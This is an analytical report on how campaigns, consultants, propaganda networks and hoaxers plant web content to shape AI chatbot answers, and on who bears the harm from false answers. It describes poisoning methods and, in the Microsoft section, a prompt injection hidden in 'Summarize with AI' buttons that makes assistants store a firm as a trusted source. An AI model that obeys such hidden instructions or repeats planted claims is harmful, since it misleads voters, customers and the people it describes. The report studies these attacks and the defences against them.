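The polling center AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 US adults in late September (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). It found that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to decide whom to vote for.

Other surveys asked different questions and got different figures. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that in May only 15% of registered voters expected to ask a chatbot about candidates. Schaul and Duncan's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (2026) cites a National Conference on Citizenship survey which found that two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information. AP-NORC's figure is probably more reliable than Caucus AI's, which came from people recruited through online ads and text messages. But AP-NORC's figure covers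 all kinds of elections, so the share who ask about a council seat is presumably smaller.

Many of these voters get wrong answers even when nobody is known to have interfered. McQue's NPR story, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), describes a test of seven chatbots. In October, 13.9% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong about one time in three and ChatGPT about one in ten. Anthropic objected that part of the test used Claude's programming interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit behind the test said it got comparable results on the web.

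A false registration deadline in a chatbot's answer is therefore poor evidence that a rival planted it. To show that a campaign changed an answer, an investigator has to compare that answer with the errors the chatbot makes without one.

### Candidates who write for chatbots

The simplest documented method is to publish honest information about yourself. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes Dustin Lloyd, who ran in a Democratic primary for Missouri's state legislature. Chatbots gave only basic information about him and left out his focus on small businesses. He published a Q&A about himself on his campaign website, and the chatbots later connected his personal history to his policies. This is one candidate's story with no comparison, but the Q&A plausibly caused the change, because a minor candidate's own website may be most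 of what a search for his name returns.

In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to seek office, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. However, WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) points out that a chatbot first has to find the race and then the candidate. Haines also says that chatbots are surprisingly willing to tell people whom to vote for. NPR's test partly supports this. All five chatbots it tried declined at first, but after two or three prompts, four gave liberal and conservative voters a list of candidates to consider.

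Clear pages may also help in a race that gets a lot of coverage. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study of Georgia's Senate race in which chatbots kept returning to Senator Jon Ossoff's issue pages, which the researchers called detailed and clearly labeled. In Guerra and colleagues' experiment, the way a page was written made no detectable difference, but those pages had almost no competition, unlike Ossoff's.

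A challenger can publish plans but has no congressional voting record to publish. In *How AI Candidate Comparisons Hurt Democratic Challengers*, Labandibar (2026) describes asking ChatGPT about Ohio's 7th congressional district. It gave a comparison, presented as neutral, that listed the incumbent's committee posts and legislation and then noted that the challenger had no record in Congress. This is Labandibar's impression from using one tool, and she volunteers to make candidates more visible to chatbots.

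Consultants offer more aggressive services. The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters story, describes a proposal that the Texas firm Visigent wrote for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. The plan involved hundreds of policy pages, paid placements on sites that chatbots already cite, and posts on Reddit. The firm would then keep revising the material until chatbots' answers reflected his platform. Such services cost from hundreds of dollars a month for monitoring to tens of thousands with consulting and media buying, so an actor with a small budget could afford the full service only briefly.

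The proposal shows what a firm was selling, but there is no evidence that Minogue's campaign, which did not respond to Reuters, bought the service or that the service works. Visigent says its clients include six political campaigns but won't name them. The Washington news outlet NOTUS reported that many political operatives had barely thought about chatbots. Pat Dennis, who runs the liberal group American Bridge 21st Century, told the outlet that "nobody has written that playbook yet".

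### Newspapers about one candidate

The clearest case of deception is a network of websites that imitate local newspapers. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), an NPR report, describes ten sites that each promote one Democrat in a competitive US House race. They belong to a group of 37 that a security firm identified, and the rest promote candidates for federal, state and local offices, including judges. One of the ten, the Kalamazoo Beacon, describes itself as covering Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but all 16 stories it had published were about the Democratic candidate Sean McCann.

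NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in McCann's district care about affordability. ChatGPT put McCann first, said he had the most detailed published plan, and linked to the Beacon. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of NPR's test. Google's products avoided promoting the sites, according to Huo. Guerra and colleagues likewise found that new websites did better with ChatGPT than with Gemini.

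A citation doesn't show that the site changed the answer. McCann may well have had the most detailed plan, and ChatGPT might have put him first based on his own website alone. To find out, someone would have to ask the same questions with the network's pages removed from the search results.

NPR could not find out who runs the sites. The House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement, and one of the promoted candidates said she didn't know who was behind them. The operator could be a wealthy group or one enthusiast, so the network doesn't prove that a small-budget actor has done this, but it suggests that one could. Having an AI system write sixteen articles would cost well under a dollar, and a volunteer could put them online in a weekend.

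### One person's voter guide

A single person can reach far more voters than that, apparently without meaning to mislead anyone. Ben Torres Ezrick, a former technology executive, used AI agents to collect information on thousands of candidates for a website called the Ballot Brief, which he hoped chatbots would read. For the Washington Post article *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*, Duncan and Schaul (2026) worked with a data firm to ask chatbots for a voter guide for an address in each of the country's 3,100 counties. ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%.

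The site merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia into one profile and credited an Ohio senator with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office. Copilot repeated the second error. ChatGPT also cited a small site, whose owner told the Post, "I'm just a guy with a laptop," and then gave the wrong congressional district for an address in Burke County, Georgia.

These were mistakes, but a deliberate falsehood on the same pages would have spread the same way. A voter guide may be an especially effective place to plant one, because it covers thousands of minor candidates about whom little else has been written, and a false entry can sit among mostly accurate ones. Nobody has reported a case of this.

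Small AI-written sites had this opportunity partly because of an accident. Ballotpedia, an established reference site with a staff of about 90, had been blocking ChatGPT because of faulty security settings. Two researchers who had worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign discovered the block, and Ballotpedia lifted it in October. The block had left ChatGPT with something like a data void on a well-covered subject, which the small sites could fill. The reporters can't say how much of the Ballot Brief's 22% share was due to the block. That share fell to 4% after the Post told OpenAI about its results, but ChatGPT was regaining access to Ballotpedia at around the same time.

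### Methods with little or no record

Small political groups could use other methods to change AI answers, but there is little sign that they have. An obvious one is organized editing of Wikipedia, especially with the kind of timed edit Carlini and colleagues studied. But there seems to be no documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which a local group edited a reference site for this purpose and someone measured the effect.

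Some activists publish text to spoil AI training data, and junk sites such as Poison Fountain are the best-documented example. The activists who run these sites want to damage AI models in general, and they publish errors on many subjects rather than hundreds of documents that make the same claim about a pipeline or a school closure. No public evidence shows that activists have changed a commercial model's answer about a local issue through its training data.

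Automated propaganda is also more advanced in the laboratory than in any documented local campaign. For *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) had four small models, running on ordinary hardware, write 11,520 replies to Reddit discussions as eight invented people, from far left to far right. A language model then scored how well each reply matched its character. Olejnik concludes that both large and small actors could fully automate such work. But he did not post the replies online or test whether they persuaded anyone, and the scoring model was a version of one of the four that wrote them.

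A false accusation against a local candidate might be the most damaging use, but the evidence for this is indirect. When the researchers in NPR's story asked chatbots about criticisms made by candidates' opponents, the chatbots generally used less trustworthy sources, perhaps because reputable outlets seldom repeat such attacks, at least in the opponents' words. This suggests that a page of invented accusations would face weaker competition than a page of praise. But in the one test of planted criticism, about an invented marketer named Fred Brazeal, most AI models ignored the planted pages.

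### Getting people to ask the prepared question

In Guerra and colleagues' experiment, the user's question already contained the planted term or claim. A political group can teach people that term through its members, mailing list and meetings, but a roofer's rival has no obvious way to teach it to homeowners.

The sociologist Francesca Tripodi studied how political organizers use this advantage. Guerra and colleagues recount her description of evangelical church groups in the United States, where people were told to look up an upcoming tax bill themselves and not trust mainstream coverage. Organizers can supply search terms instead of making the argument in person, as long as most pages that use those terms take their side. People tend to trust these pages more because they feel they found them independently and forget who suggested the search.

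Organizers can also use a phrase to influence people they have never met. White nationalists published pages built around the term "black on white crime". A man who searched for it then read more about white nationalism, and in 2015 he killed nine people at a church in South Carolina.

Chatbots could make this method more effective, because a reader may take a chatbot's single fluent answer for a neutral second opinion. Suppose opponents of a zoning plan call it the "Maple Street giveaway" on their leaflets and publish the only web page that uses the name. A resident who asks a chatbot about the "giveaway" could easily get the opponents' account, perhaps with a caveat.

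This is an inference from two separate bodies of evidence. Tripodi studied people using search engines, and Guerra and colleagues tested chatbots with no organizers involved. Nobody has measured how many people look up a phrase after reading it on a leaflet. Those who do may mostly be supporters already, in which case the answer would strengthen their views but win few new votes.

### What the Pravda network shows

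The Pravda network, a collection of Kremlin-linked websites, is the best-known attempt to influence chatbots by publishing text, and it is far bigger than anything a local group could manage. Pulse Z reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization, found that the network published up to 23,000 articles a day at its peak. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about the network's false claims and reported that the chatbots repeated those claims in 33% of answers. Lawfare calls deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems this way "LLM grooming".

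Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for grouping answers that repeated a false claim with answers that warned about it. In their own test, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to the network.

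Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cited the Pravda network because reputable outlets hadn't covered the details they were asked about, not because the network had flooded the web. Their main evidence is which questions produced the links. Of the 13 questions, three were about widely debunked falsehoods, five came from NewsGuard, and five closely matched details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. None of the 34 links appeared in the 96 answers about widely debunked falsehoods.

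The averages are low, but the chatbots differed widely. Nearly all of the links came from Copilot, which answered the ten narrow questions 80 times, so it must have linked to the network in about 40% of those answers. Most of its answers cautioned the reader, but about a third of the 30 that didn't support the false claim presented the Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

The test also provides little evidence about the training route. A link shows that a chatbot found a page through search. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim cited a Pravda link as support, and the study can't show whether the other 17 came from training data, other websites or the models' own guesses.

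Riddle, an online journal about Russia, argues that the two explanations are compatible. NewsGuard asked mostly about obscure claims, which is also where Alyukov and colleagues found the links. A propagandist can fill data voids on purpose, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be trying to do so. A network that publishes thousands of articles a day will also fill many data voids by chance.

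This suggests that publishing a huge number of pages mainly helps an actor influence answers on many subjects. The Pravda network wants to do that, but opponents of one zoning plan have only one gap to fill. Guerra and colleagues' single pages appeared in 31% of answers, compared with 8% for the whole Pravda network. The comparison is loose, because Guerra and colleagues chose topics with little reliable coverage, while some of the Pravda questions were about claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked. But the Pravda results also suggest that even a huge number of articles won't get a network cited on claims that reputable outlets have covered well.

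### Changing a fact and changing a mind

Two large experiments from 2025 show that chatbots can change political views. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two main candidates in an election. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward him. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

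In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. A conversation with one of OpenAI's models was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and Olejnik notes that it let a small open model match or beat GPT-4o in several settings. Conversations packed with information were the most persuasive, but the more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate.

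The chatbots in these studies were told to persuade and answered each person's objections over several turns, so the results don't show what a planted page can do. A volunteer who publishes a page about a council candidate can't instruct ChatGPT to persuade voters. At best, one claim from the page appears in an answer that also describes the other candidates, and the voter may read it once and move on. A small group could build its own persuasive chatbot, but it would have to get voters to use it, and the chatbot wouldn't change what other AI systems say.

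Still, the experiments give some reason to think that planted claims could matter. David Rand, who worked on both, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that models are persuasive because "they come up with facts or factual claims" and explain them clearly. If models persuade mainly through factual claims, a false one in an otherwise neutral answer might have some effect, though neither experiment measured this.

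A rough calculation shows how small the effect on a local race could be:

votes changed = voters × share who ask AI × share of answers changed × share who switch

Suppose 5,000 people vote in a council race and 10% use AI to decide, as in AP-NORC's survey. If a campaign changes half of the answers they get and 2% of the people who read a changed answer switch candidates, it gains 5,000 × 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 5 votes. Half is generous, because ChatGPT cited the fake newspapers about half the time in NPR's test, and not every citation changes an answer. The 2% is a guess. If 10% switched instead, the campaign would gain 25 votes, enough to decide only a very close race.

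False information about how to vote can do harm without changing anyone's political views, because a voter who believes a wrong registration deadline can lose the chance to vote. A planted page would have to compete with the correct dates that election offices publish, but the October test shows that chatbots sometimes get such dates wrong even without planted pages.

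## Who bears the harm

False answers can harm the people who believe them, such as a voter given the wrong registration deadline, or the people they describe, such as a roofer falsely said to have a fraud conviction. False claims are easier to plant about obscure people and firms, but fewer people ask about them, so they may not bear most of the harm. Some false answers also harm the reader far more than anyone they mention.

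### Four parties

A false answer can harm the person or organization it is about, readers who act on it, honest competitors and the public. Who is harmed most depends on the kind of claim.

If an AI system repeats invented complaints about a roofer, he loses jobs. A homeowner who turns him down may end up with a worse or more expensive firm, but usually loses less than he does. Other honest roofers may get more work.

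False praise mainly harms buyers. If somebody pays $200 for a worthless Apollo-9, the invented wristband from Chinese state television, instead of buying a real band on which the maker would have earned $40, the buyer loses $200 and the maker of the real band loses $40. When the product is good, competitors bear more of the harm. A competent roofer who pays for fake reviews does his customers little harm, but he takes jobs from other competent roofers.

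The public bears losses that don't fall on any one reader or firm. A false claim about a zoning plan can affect a whole town, including people who never asked an AI system about it.

### A small restaurant and a national chain

For any one of these parties, the expected harm from a planted claim is roughly:

expected harm = questions asked per month × chance of a false answer × chance the reader acts on it × loss per reader × months until correction

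If someone plants the claim that a restaurant failed a hygiene inspection, the restaurant loses the profit from each reader who eats elsewhere as a result, perhaps several times. This applies to both a small restaurant and a national chain.

| | Small restaurant | National chain |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per month | 100 | 200,000 |
| Chance of a false answer | 30% | 3% |
| Chance the reader acts on it | 20% | 10% |
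| Profit lost per reader | $30 | $20 |
| Months until correction | 12 | 1 |
| Total loss | $2,160 | $12,000 |
| Annual profit | $50,000 | $100 million |
| Loss as a share of annual profit | 4.3% | 0.012% |

The 30% is close to what Guerra and colleagues got with one page on a subject nobody else had covered, so it is a high estimate for a restaurant that already has a few reviews. The other figures are guesses. The chain's chance of a false answer is set lower because many accurate pages compete with the planted one. Its customers are also less likely to act on the claim, because many have eaten there, and its press office can complain sooner.

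On these assumptions, the chain loses more money, but the restaurant loses 360 times as large a share of its profit. Changing one assumption at a time gives two other outcomes.

| Change | Restaurant's loss | Chain's loss | Who loses more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,160 (4.3%) | $12,000 (0.012%) | The chain in total, the restaurant as a share |
| The chain gets a correction in three days | $2,160 (4.3%) | $1,200 (0.0012%) | The restaurant on both measures |
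| The restaurant has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being a target, and the chain is certain to be one | $2.16 (0.004%) | $12,000 (0.012%) | The chain on both measures |

The last row matters because the formula assumes that somebody has already planted the claim. Famous firms probably attract more attackers, and there are far more small restaurants than national chains. If the average restaurant is less than 1/360 as likely to be targeted as the chain, its expected loss is smaller than the chain's even as a share of profit, though a restaurant that is targeted still loses 4.3%.

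Even when a chain is large, if the false claim is about one branch and a local franchisee owns it, most of the loss falls on a business about as small as the independent restaurant.

The profit per customer can matter more than the number of questions. Suppose only 20 people a month ask about a roofer who earns $3,000 per job. If the restaurant's other figures apply, he loses 20 × 0.30 × 0.20 × $3,000 × 12 = $43,200 a year, more than the chain loses.

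### Wolf River Electric

The best-documented loss of this kind comes from a false answer that nobody is known to have planted. Wolf River Electric, which sells and installs solar panels in Minnesota, sued Google for defamation. Its *Summons* (2025) says employees discovered in September 2024 that Google's AI answers described a lawsuit by the state's attorney general against the company, with details such as hidden fees and high-pressure sales tactics. There was no such lawsuit. The attorney general had sued other solar companies and lenders, and PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* attributes the error to a mix-up with those cases.

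Google's search box also suggested phrases such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who had typed only the company's name. Someone who plants a claim usually has to get people to ask a question that brings it up, but here the search engine suggested the question.

In nine days in March 2025, four customers backed out of deals worth about $390,000 after reading about the supposed lawsuit. One of them cancelled a $150,000 contract even though the chief executive had explained that the claim was false. According to Wolf River Electric, competitors also used the claim to win customers, so they got the benefit of a smear campaign without paying for one. The public bore a little of the harm too, because some answers advised readers to complain to the attorney general, and several customers did.

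The $390,000 is the price of the work, not the profit Wolf River lost, and one of the four deals was only a proposal. The company also has an interest in a high total. *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes a letter in which Wolf River put its damages for 2024 alone at $24.7 million, more than 60 times the losses it itemized for March. The company later raised its estimate to between $110 million and $210 million. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed a deadline, a ruling that doesn't settle whether any of these figures is right.

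*Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025), The Star's reprint of a New York Times story, reports that a search in November 2025 still produced the false claim, 14 months after the company had discovered it. Google told the Times that it had acted quickly to fix the problem.

Wolf River is the state's largest solar contractor, and Today's General Counsel's *Lawsuit Tests Defamation Law's Application to AI Hallucinations* (2025) puts its staff at 200. Its sales representatives noticed the cancellations and asked why, and it has its own lawyer to keep records and sue. A two-person installer could lose customers the same way without ever learning why.

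### How readers treat AI answers

Wolf River's customers could have checked the claim by opening the pages that Google cited. Two of the four pages cited for the first false answer never mentioned the company. But readers rarely open sources. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* describes a Pew Research Center analysis of nearly 69,000 Google searches that 900 US adults made in March 2025. These users clicked on a source inside an AI Overview only 1% of the time.

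| | With an AI Overview | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The Overviews may not have caused all of this difference, because they appear more often on questions that a short summary can answer. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) also found that people clicked on cited sources about 1% of the time. But it also covers a month of browsing by 900 Americans, so it probably uses the same data and is not independent confirmation.

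People seem to check chatbots a little more often, at least in one study. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that ChatGPT users checked the most, hovering over references about 22% of the time and clicking on about 12%. Participants often agreed with an answer without looking at its references. They were mostly satisfied even with Qwen, whose references were less accurate.

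A reader who doesn't open a source may not act on the claim either. Few people would investigate a restaurant before buying a $15 lunch, but someone about to spend $150,000 on solar panels has good reason to. One of Wolf River's customers checked the false answer by sending a screenshot of it to a sales representative and raising concerns. The company's list of losses leaves out anyone who checked and stayed, so it can't show what share of readers acted on the claim.

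There is even less evidence about how often readers notice that an answer is false. Participants in a study by Peng and colleagues were poor at telling true facts from altered ones, especially on obscure topics. But the study tested general facts, and people may be better or worse at judging a claim about a firm they are thinking of hiring.

A well-informed reader can prevent the harm. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. According to The Star, the journalist didn't trust the answer and quickly found that it was wrong, which was one reason a Georgia court dismissed Walters' case against OpenAI. In the formula, the chance that this reader would act on the claim was zero, so the expected harm was zero, however damaging the accusation.

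### A disease with no patients

Some false claims aren't about a real person or thing that could be harmed. Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, the fake eye condition, to show her students how text on the web ends up in a chatbot's answers. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that her team began in early 2024 with two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted without review). By April, Copilot was calling the disease rare and Gemini was attributing it to blue light. The chatbots most likely found the text by searching, since a few months is probably too short for it to have been used in a model's training.

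Some of the questions described discolored eyelids without naming the disease. This is more worrying than a chatbot explaining a term the user supplied, because patients could get the false answer without having heard of bixonimania. The risk to any one patient was still fairly small. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that chatbots suggested her disease only after ruling out conjunctivitis, allergies and other explanations. She had also consulted doctors and patients beforehand to limit the damage.

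The harm fell on readers and the public, because no company makes or competes with a disease. The clearest damage was to the medical literature. The journal article that cited Osmanovic Thunström's work described bixonimania as an emerging condition, which she thinks made it look more real to the chatbots. The newsletter aicentral reports that the journal, Cureus, retracted the article only after Nature had asked about it. The hoax then led to a viral thread that made the doubtful claim that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people.

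Medical language may make false claims harder to catch. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* argues that readers take clinical wording itself as a sign of reliability. The article cites a test by Omar and colleagues, with 3.4 million prompts and 20 models, in which safety filters couldn't reliably tell true claims from invented ones in familiar clinical language. The test is better evidence that clinical wording misleads AI systems than that it misleads readers.

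### Three stories about a paperweight company

The best-known test of what happens when false stories about a brand contradict each other used Xarumei, a paperweight company that Makosiewicz invented. His employer, Ahrefs, sells a tool that monitors what AI systems say about brands, and he recommends it in his article.

He built the company's website in about an hour, then asked eight AI products 56 leading questions, such as how the company was handling the backlash over a defective batch. Next he published the company's denials and the three false stories, which also contradicted one another. A blog post described 23 artisans in a made-up Californian city, a supposed insider on Reddit put the workshop in Seattle, and an "investigation" on the blogging site Medium placed it in Portland.

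When he repeated the questions, Gemini and Perplexity used planted claims in 37–39% of their answers. Two ChatGPT models did so in under 7% of theirs and cited the official denials in 84%. The Medium article was the most effective, probably because it corrected some obvious lies before adding its own. This complicates correcting false answers, because a page that debunks one false claim can be used to spread another.

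These percentages measure only the chance of a false answer. Few customers would avoid a paperweight because an AI system got the founder's name or the workshop's location wrong, so the loss per reader would often be close to zero. A false claim about a defective batch would cost a real company much more.

Search Engine Journal questions Claude's perfect first-round score for scepticism because Claude had either refused or been unable to visit the company's website. After the false stories appeared, Claude kept saying that Xarumei didn't exist. This was correct because the company was invented, but the same answer would harm an honest firm that opened last month.

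Incident records can also count false answers as losses. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* classes Germain's hot-dog hoax as an incident in which harm had already occurred, because AI systems had passed a falsehood on to users. Probably no one lost money over it. A count of such incidents would therefore be of little use in working out who bears the harm.

### Famous names

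Famous people can also suffer serious losses. Ashley MacIsaac, an award-winning Canadian fiddler, sued Google after an AI summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026) attributes a concert's cancellation to the error. MacIsaac dropped the case in August, according to The Canadian Press' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026).

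Fame does not guarantee a quick correction either. James Keene, whose life inspired an Apple TV series, alleges that AI Overviews published false claims about him from May 2025 until at least late September 2026, including that he was serving a life sentence for three murders. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he says he told Google long before then that the claims were wrong. He has not proved his allegations. If the chain in the example also had to wait 12 months for a correction, its loss would rise to $144,000, or 0.14% of its profit, compared with 4.3% for the restaurant.

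Court cases are a poor guide to who suffers most. The Star counted at least six US defamation suits over AI-generated content in two years, and most of the people it describes are broadcasters or political influencers, who are also the most likely to have lawyers and get press coverage. Smaller firms occasionally appear in court. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) describes a case in which AI Overviews falsely linked two local publishers to scams. These cases seem to involve AI systems' own errors, so they don't show whom a manipulator would target.

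A correction may also not last. Seer Interactive traced the claim about its high turnover of account managers to a 2018 review that several directories had copied, which made one complaint look like several. The claim appeared 67 times when the agency tested questions about itself. Seer published its actual staff retention rate, 79.2%, and Perplexity cited the figure the same day. But Perplexity later changed the sources it used, and the citations had disappeared by February. Republishing the figure helped. Seer sells marketing services, so it benefits if clients believe they need constant upkeep. Still, a firm without a marketing department would struggle to do even as much as Seer did.

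### Honest newcomers

Cheap visibility also has benefits. Some small brands that buy GEO have good products that few people have heard of. If a new roofer's accurate pages get him into AI answers, he gains work and homeowners have another choice. Rules that kept every unfamiliar name out of the answers would protect established firms from honest competition as well as from fraud.

The newcomer may still be at a disadvantage against a less honest one. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites experiments in which AI search engines, unlike Google, favored third-party sources over a brand's own pages and social media posts. An honest roofer who opened last month has a website and perhaps no outside coverage, while a dishonest one can pay for articles that look like independent reviews. Favoring outside sources is sensible when they are genuine, but it also helps people who fake them.

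Both also compete with a growing amount of machine-written text. *User First Intelligence* cites another study in which a detector classed as AI-generated about 16% of the sources that four chatbots cited for 712 queries. Such pages can be accurate, and detectors make mistakes. Still, a large volume of machine-written text makes it harder for a genuine customer's review to stand out.

### Smaller languages

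Speakers of smaller languages are in a similar position to the small restaurant. Their language usually has fewer pages to compete with a planted one, and probably fewer journalists to notice it. But fewer people ask questions in that language, which limits the total harm.

Suppose people ask 100,000 questions about a subject in English and 5% of the answers are false, for a total of 5,000. If people asked only 1,000 questions about it in another language, there could be at most 1,000 false answers. If 30% of the answers in that language were false, there would be only 300, but each person who asked would be six times as likely to get one as an English speaker.

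It is unclear whether the chance is higher in smaller languages. Luo and Chen compared only Chinese and English, both very large languages, and the effect of language varied widely between models. Nobody seems to have published matching false pages in a large language and a small one and compared the answers.

An AI system can sometimes use English pages when pages in another language are missing. This could protect a Latvian speaker who asks about a common medicine, because there are many accurate English pages about it. It would do little for a restaurant in a small Latvian town, because there are probably no English pages about the restaurant.

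## What makes manipulation harder or dearer

AI companies, websites, courts and the targets of false claims can all make those claims harder or more expensive to plant. Most of their measures also harm honest people. A new roofer with a two-page website may lose more from a strict defence than the rival who attacks him, because the rival can buy extra pages for a few dollars each.

### What Google and Microsoft forbid

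eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026) covered Germain's hot-dog hoax on February 23, 2026, and Google changed its spam policies on May 15. The old definition of spam covered techniques that deceive users or manipulate search systems "into ranking content highly", and the new one adds attempts to manipulate AI responses in Google Search (Schwartz, *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*). Google said it wanted to clarify the scope of its policies. PPC Land (2026) points out that the update applies existing rules and adds no new ones, so the hoax may have had nothing to do with it.

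Sites that break Google's rules may rank lower or disappear from its results. Anyone can report a site. Google says it uses reports to improve its detection systems, but it doesn't promise to act on each one.

Google's spam rules fit mass campaigns better than single pages. Its examples include similar pages aimed at different cities, large numbers of AI-written pages that add nothing, and groups of sites set up to hide how much they publish. A page of invented complaints about one roofer breaks the general rule if somebody wrote it to change AI answers, but it has none of the patterns that a program could look for. A rival who used a throwaway site also loses only a cheap domain name if penalized, while a company that has spent years building its own site has much more to lose.

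Another Google policy covers articles that outsiders place on an established site mainly to borrow its ranking. Outside the European Economic Area, Google may penalize these pages in search results. Inside it, Google may treat them as separate from the rest of the site, so they rank on their own merits. Either way, the buyer loses the visibility he paid for. But the policy exempts press-release services, forums and comment sections. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites a Cornell Tech paper on why the AI rule is difficult to enforce at the source. Forum comments are hard to police because Google is unlikely to demote Reddit over 13 planted words in one thread.

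Microsoft rewrote its guidelines for Bing in February 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, the section on keyword stuffing now also covers text designed to trigger AI citations, and a longer section deals with manipulating the language models behind Bing and Copilot. The rule on machine-generated content became softer. The old guidelines treated all such content as malicious, while the new ones warn only that Bing may leave it out when it is published in large amounts without editorial checks.

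Microsoft has also added protections against instructions that companies hide in "Summarize with AI" buttons. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) reports that clicking one of these buttons could make the reader's own assistant store the company as a trusted source.

Bing can act quickly when prominent people complain. In July 2026, two well-known search consultants, Glenn Gabe and Lily Ray, drew attention to a site that was surging in ChatGPT despite having no visibility in Google. Krishna Madhavan, a product manager at Bing, replied on July 8 that his team would look into it. By July 10, all of the site's roughly 90,000 pages had disappeared from Bing, Search Engine Roundtable reports. Madhavan then wrote that Bing doesn't do one-off removals because they aren't scalable, meaning that it acts against every site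 that uses a given type of spam. Even so, the timing suggests that the complaint helped. A roofer who reports one page has no such following, and a single page gives Bing little basis for acting against a whole type of spam.

### Whether the rules have worked

Most of the evidence concerns "best of" lists in which a company ranks itself first, probably because such lists are easy to count. In early 2026, Search Engine Land reported Ray's finding that several software and business brands had lost 30–50% of their search visibility within weeks, mainly in sections full of these lists. Google had not confirmed any update. The losses began in January, before the BBC story and the new wording, so neither could have caused them.

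A page that drops in ordinary search rankings can still appear in AI answers. Peec AI's *Self-promotional listicles analysis* found that self-promotional lists made up a stable share of cited lists across six AI products from December 2025 to February 2026. Seer Interactive reported a 30% drop in ChatGPT's list citations, but AI Overviews cited lists as much as before, or more, on the same questions. According to PPC Land, Wikipedia and Reddit gained the share of ChatGPT's citations that lists lost. Anyone can post on Reddit, so some manipulators may have moved there.

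Ray later examined whether Google recommended the companies whose self-promoting lists it cited. In Search Engine Journal's *Why Calling Yourself The Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, she describes collecting Google's answers to 100 questions about the best business software on three dates between April and June 2026. Eighty of the questions produced an AI Overview. The Overviews cited a company's self-promoting list 323 times, and in 224 of those cases (69%) they did not recommend the company. For "best project management software", Google cited lists by Wrike, Paymo, Celoxis and Kanbanchi but recommended their competitors Asana, Monday, ClickUp and Notion, which were all on those lists.

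Ray believes that Google changed how it treats these lists, but the 69% doesn't establish this, because she combines the three dates and gives no earlier figure for comparison. The figure shows that a citation is a poor measure of success. The companies that Google recommended generally had far more links and mentions elsewhere, so an honest but little-known company would presumably struggle to get recommended too.

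The study that PPC Land covers seems to contradict reports of a crackdown. Kevin Indig, a growth adviser, analyzed 60,000 Google searches in August 2026 and found that 62% of the lists written by vendors had gained search traffic since January, with a median gain of 38%. If his sample contained only lists that still ranked in August, it would have missed those that Google had already pushed out of the rankings. Both findings could also be right if Google penalized only a small group of vendors that used such lists heavily.

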